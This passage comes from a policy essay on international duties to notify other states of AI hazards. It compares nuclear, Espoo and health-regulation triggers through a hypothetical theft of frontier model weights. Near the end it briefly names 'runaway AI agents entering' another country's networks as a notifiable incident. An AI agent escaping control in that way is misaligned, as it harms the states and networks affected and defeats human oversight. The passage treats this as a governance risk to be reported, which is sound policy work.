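It may also be unclear which state should send the notice. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) warns that harmful AI systems may be impossible to link to one jurisdiction. For example, an American company might train a model in a Norwegian data centre and keep copies in five other countries. The International Law Commission gives priority to the state where an activity takes place, and expects each state to comply if several have jurisdiction. Duplicate notices would do less damage than no notice, as at the occupied Zaporizhzhia plant.

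A private company will usually know about an AI hazard first, whichever state is responsible. The nuclear convention makes the state responsible for reporting accidents at privately run plants, which worked at Fukushima because Japan already required nuclear operators to report to it. Many governments have no such rule for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the twenty had no reporting duty at all, and two more, France and Germany, relied on EU law for theirs.

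Some existing duties are incomplete. The same survey looks for four elements: an authority to report to, a trigger, a time limit and a consequence for failing to report. The EU's rule for the most powerful general-purpose models has an authority, a trigger and fines, but it requires reports "without undue delay" rather than by a fixed deadline.

A company can also have warning signs of harm that incident rules would miss. OpenAI's systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. When Gomez and colleagues tested their flow chart on this case, the result was "discard" because the AI had not caused the attack.

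*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes named contacts at each developer and at a government agency, linked by a 24-hour telephone line. It takes the idea from the American nuclear regulator. To warn other countries, the agency would also need authority to write to them.

Britain's arrangements for disease are a useful model. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005*, a protocol updated in September 2025, only the UK Health Security Agency may notify WHO of disease events. The agency's own experts assess the event, the health department approves the notice, and the agency sends it within 24 hours of the assessment. Because the same agency employs the experts and sends the notices, it avoids much of the gap between expertise and authority that Asia Society found in Washington and Beijing. A reluctant minister could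 still delay approval.

### Hazards that outsiders cannot see

A model can become dangerous without any event that an outsider would notice, as Mythos did. The parties to the Espoo Convention faced a similar difficulty with old reactors, and they listed typical situations that count as extending a reactor's lifetime. An AI agreement could list moments that a developer cannot overlook, such as the end of a large training run, the first wide use of a model inside the company and the publication of its weights.

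The International Law Commission decided against attaching a list of activities to its draft. It thought that new technology would soon make the list out of date, and that the risk usually depends on how and where people carry out an activity. Both objections apply to AI, but a list of points in a model's development should stay current longer than a list of models or test scores.

The scientists in Venice preferred a trigger based on testing. They suggested "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing an agreed red line, such as helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. This would aim the duty at the models that matter most, but a developer could avoid it by not running the tests.

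*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which proposes a duty to give notice of certain military uses of AI, acknowledges the same weakness. The duty applies only once a government itself makes a finding about an operation, so a government can avoid the duty by never making the finding. To address this, the paper proposes requiring notice when someone authorises the operation. For frontier models, the equivalent would be requiring notice when a company begins training a model or decides to release it, whether or not the company has tested for a particular danger.

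Nuclear law has never had to deal with copying. Fallout decays and thins out as it travels, whereas every copy of a stolen model is as capable as the original. Infectious disease is closer to model theft than fallout is, because each country it reaches can become a new source. Under a rule like the one for infected travellers in the health regulations, a government that found a stolen model running on a server in its territory would report it, wherever the theft happened.

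Outsiders have few ways to detect trouble inside an AI company. After the Nyonoksa explosion, they could establish little because most of the evidence stayed in one country. WHO partly makes up for a similar problem by using unofficial reports, and AI also has some outside observers. Gomez and colleagues describe how security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million of the codes that programs use to log in to online services. Little harm resulted, and the case counted as an "alert" on the flow chart. No binding AI rule requires anyone to report such near misses.

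### What governments could keep secret

Companies will want to protect trade secrets, and governments will want to protect military secrets. The nuclear convention offers a sensible compromise by letting a state supply detailed information in confidence, which limits how recipients can use it. The United Nations text contains no such exception for the first notice. An AI notice could likewise combine a short first message for everyone with restricted details for those who need them.

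For classified operations, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* would require a government only to confirm that it had reviewed an operation and reached a conclusion about whether it was proportionate. That might satisfy a court or a parliamentary committee, but it wouldn't give a foreign government the information it needs to protect its power grid.

The paper also excludes defensive AI tools, to avoid discouraging states from using them. This exclusion would be hard to apply to a model such as Mythos, whose ability to find software flaws helps both users who want to repair them and users who want to exploit them.

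The nuclear powers, which kept weapons out of the binding duty in 1986, would probably insist on a similar exception for military AI. This exception would leave a wider gap, because armed forces and intelligence agencies use versions of the same models that companies sell to everyone else, so a government could describe almost any frontier model as a military system. A narrower exception would cover what a military does with a model, but not the theft of the model from a company.

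### A stolen model under three tests

Suppose a criminal group copies the weights of a frontier model from a company's servers. The model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company confirms the theft three days later. Nobody knows where the thieves are, and they have not yet attacked anyone.

An adapted nuclear trigger would treat a frontier model as the reactor and the escape of its weights as the release of radioactive material. The source state would have to notify others if the escaped copy has crossed a border, or may do so, and could be significant for another state's security. A file can cross a border in minutes and this model is dangerous, so the government would have to send a notice "forthwith", without waiting for an attack. As with radiation, though, it would be the first to judge what is significant, and a reluctant government might say that the thieves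 lacked the computing power to run the model.

The Espoo test leads to the opposite result because it applies to proposed activities, and a theft is not submitted for approval. The test would have been relevant earlier, when the company was planning to train the model. Officials would have asked whether significant harm abroad was likely, and theft is one way such harm could occur.

Whether a theft counts as likely depends partly on whether officials look at one company or at the industry. Suppose, for illustration, that each frontier developer has a 2 per cent chance of having its model weights stolen in any year, independently of the others. Over five years, a single developer's chance is about 10 per cent, which few people would call likely. With ten such developers, the chance of at least one theft is about 64 per cent. Officials who assessed each project separately would find no theft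 likely, although the industry would probably suffer one. Under the Implementation Committee's stricter reading, the source state would have to notify anyway, because nobody could exclude a theft.

The health questions need more rewriting:

1. Is the impact on public safety serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict the company's products or its country's technology?

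The first answer is debatable because nobody has been hurt yet. The second and third answers are yes, and two yes answers are enough to require notification, so the government would have to notify within 24 hours of assessing the theft.

Small changes to the story show where the tests differ.

| Situation | Nuclear trigger | Espoo test | Health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company plans to train the model | No | No on the British reading, yes on the Committee's | No |
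| The company suspects a theft but cannot confirm it | Probably yes | No | Not until officials have assessed it |
| The company confirms the theft | Yes | No | Yes |
| The company stops the thieves before they copy anything | No | No | Probably no |
| Thieves take an old model, no better than free ones | No | No | Yes, while such thefts are unusual |

A suspected theft may be the most common of these situations, since investigators can need weeks to establish what an intruder copied. The nuclear trigger suits this situation best because it covers releases that are likely as well as those that are certain. Under the health questions, a slow assessment delays the duty. The UK government partly addresses this by letting its officials discuss a strongly suspected case of a listed disease with WHO before a laboratory confirms it.

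The health questions also produce two odd results. They require a government to report the theft of a nearly harmless model, because the event is unusual and the file can spread. But if thefts became common, a new one would no longer be unusual, and a government could avoid reporting even a dangerous theft by answering yes only to the third question, about spread.

The automatic trigger that Gomez and colleagues propose for stolen weights avoids the second problem. They give three conditions for warning others before any harm occurs: there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. The hypothetical theft arguably meets all three. The old model does not meet the second condition, so an automatic trigger should cover only frontier models, and somebody would have to keep updating the definition of "frontier".

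None of this would give other countries notice before a company trains a dangerous model. An agreement would need a separate duty for that, like the one in the Espoo Convention, but preferably without the word "likely".

### Whether states would report against their interest

A duty to notify achieves little if governments report only what they are happy to reveal, and past cases are discouraging. The Soviet Union did not disclose the Chernobyl accident until Sweden noticed the fallout, and when South Africa was open about Omicron, other countries imposed travel bans almost at once. The theft of an AI model is easier to hide than a nuclear accident or a new virus variant, and admitting it would embarrass both the company and the officials responsible for supervising it.

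But hiding the theft of a model is also risky. If the thieves used the model to attack a foreign bank, investigators might work out which model it was, and the bank's government would ask who had known about the theft and for how long. It might even suspect that the source state was behind the attack. The source state would also need foreign help to find copies on servers abroad, which it could not get without explaining what it was looking for.

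Other governments could reduce the risks of reporting or penalize silence. Gomez and colleagues point out that international aviation rules require near misses to be investigated under a no-blame principle, and an AI agreement could promise that nobody would use a prompt notice as grounds for sanctions. According to Gardels, the scientists in Venice suggested making market access depend on compliance with global safety standards. That would put pressure on companies that want to sell abroad, although the United States and China are both large enough to resist it.

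These incentives are weak for a dangerous capability that only its developer has seen. In that case the duty would depend mostly on domestic law, which could make it an offence for a company to hide the danger from its own regulator. An official who received the report would still have to pass it on, but the government could no longer claim that it did not know.

### Whether recipients could use a warning

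A sceptic could say that governments warned about a stolen model have no protective measure equivalent to handing out iodine tablets after a nuclear accident. Nobody can recall the copies, and governments can seldom repair the vulnerable software themselves. Governments also ignore warnings they could have used, as many did with Covid-19 in February 2020.

Still, a government could do a good deal in the first week after a model was stolen. Frontier models generally need a lot of specialised hardware to run at a useful speed, and criminals would probably have to rent or hijack it. If warned, the government could ask cloud companies to search for the stolen files using hashes supplied by the developer. It could also order the faster updates that would have helped agencies prepare for Mythos. These measures would make many attacks harder, though they would not stop every attack, particularly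 if the thieves had their own hardware.

Officials could do less with a warning about other dangers. If a model can help people make biological weapons, a health ministry that had been warned still wouldn't know which disease to expect or when. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* describes what an agency could do after such a weapon had been made, including speeding up vaccine production and ordering social distancing. A country that had been warned could check its vaccine factories and disease surveillance sooner, but the preparation would be general and expensive. The case for a duty to warn is therefore strongest for cyberattacks.

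A warning is also of little use to a country that has nobody to receive it, as the unanswered messages in the IAEA's exercises showed. Poorer countries would need help with AI specialists as well as a telephone number, because without specialists they could not interpret the notices.

### Whether a voluntary channel could become a duty

Repetition alone would not turn regular voluntary messages on the US–China channel into a customary legal obligation, though the channel's supporters might hope it would. A government that calls every message voluntary is creating evidence that it has no duty to send them. The promises to report nuclear weapons accidents are still voluntary after forty years.

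Voluntary arrangements have become binding before, but by agreement between states. The IAEA's non-binding guidelines on reporting accidents came before the 1986 treaty, and the hotline between Washington and Moscow came 25 years before their binding agreement on missile launches. In each case, officials had already worked out much of what a notice should contain or how to send it, so negotiators had less to invent.

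A shock usually helped as well. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania did no serious harm in other countries, and no notification treaty followed. Chernobyl contaminated much of Europe, and governments adopted one within five months. Fukushima received the same severity rating as Chernobyl on the official scale but led only to a non-binding action plan. Even a major AI incident might therefore produce no treaty, especially if investigators could not agree on where it started.

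The United States and China could take a smaller step without waiting for a disaster. They could require notice of one or two kinds of incident that each would want to hear about, such as runaway AI agents entering its networks, and keep all other notice voluntary. The nuclear convention and the Espoo Convention both allow separate agreements between two or more states, so a narrow bilateral duty could later exist alongside a wider treaty. Other countries would gain little at first unless the two governments also agreed to share their notices with them.
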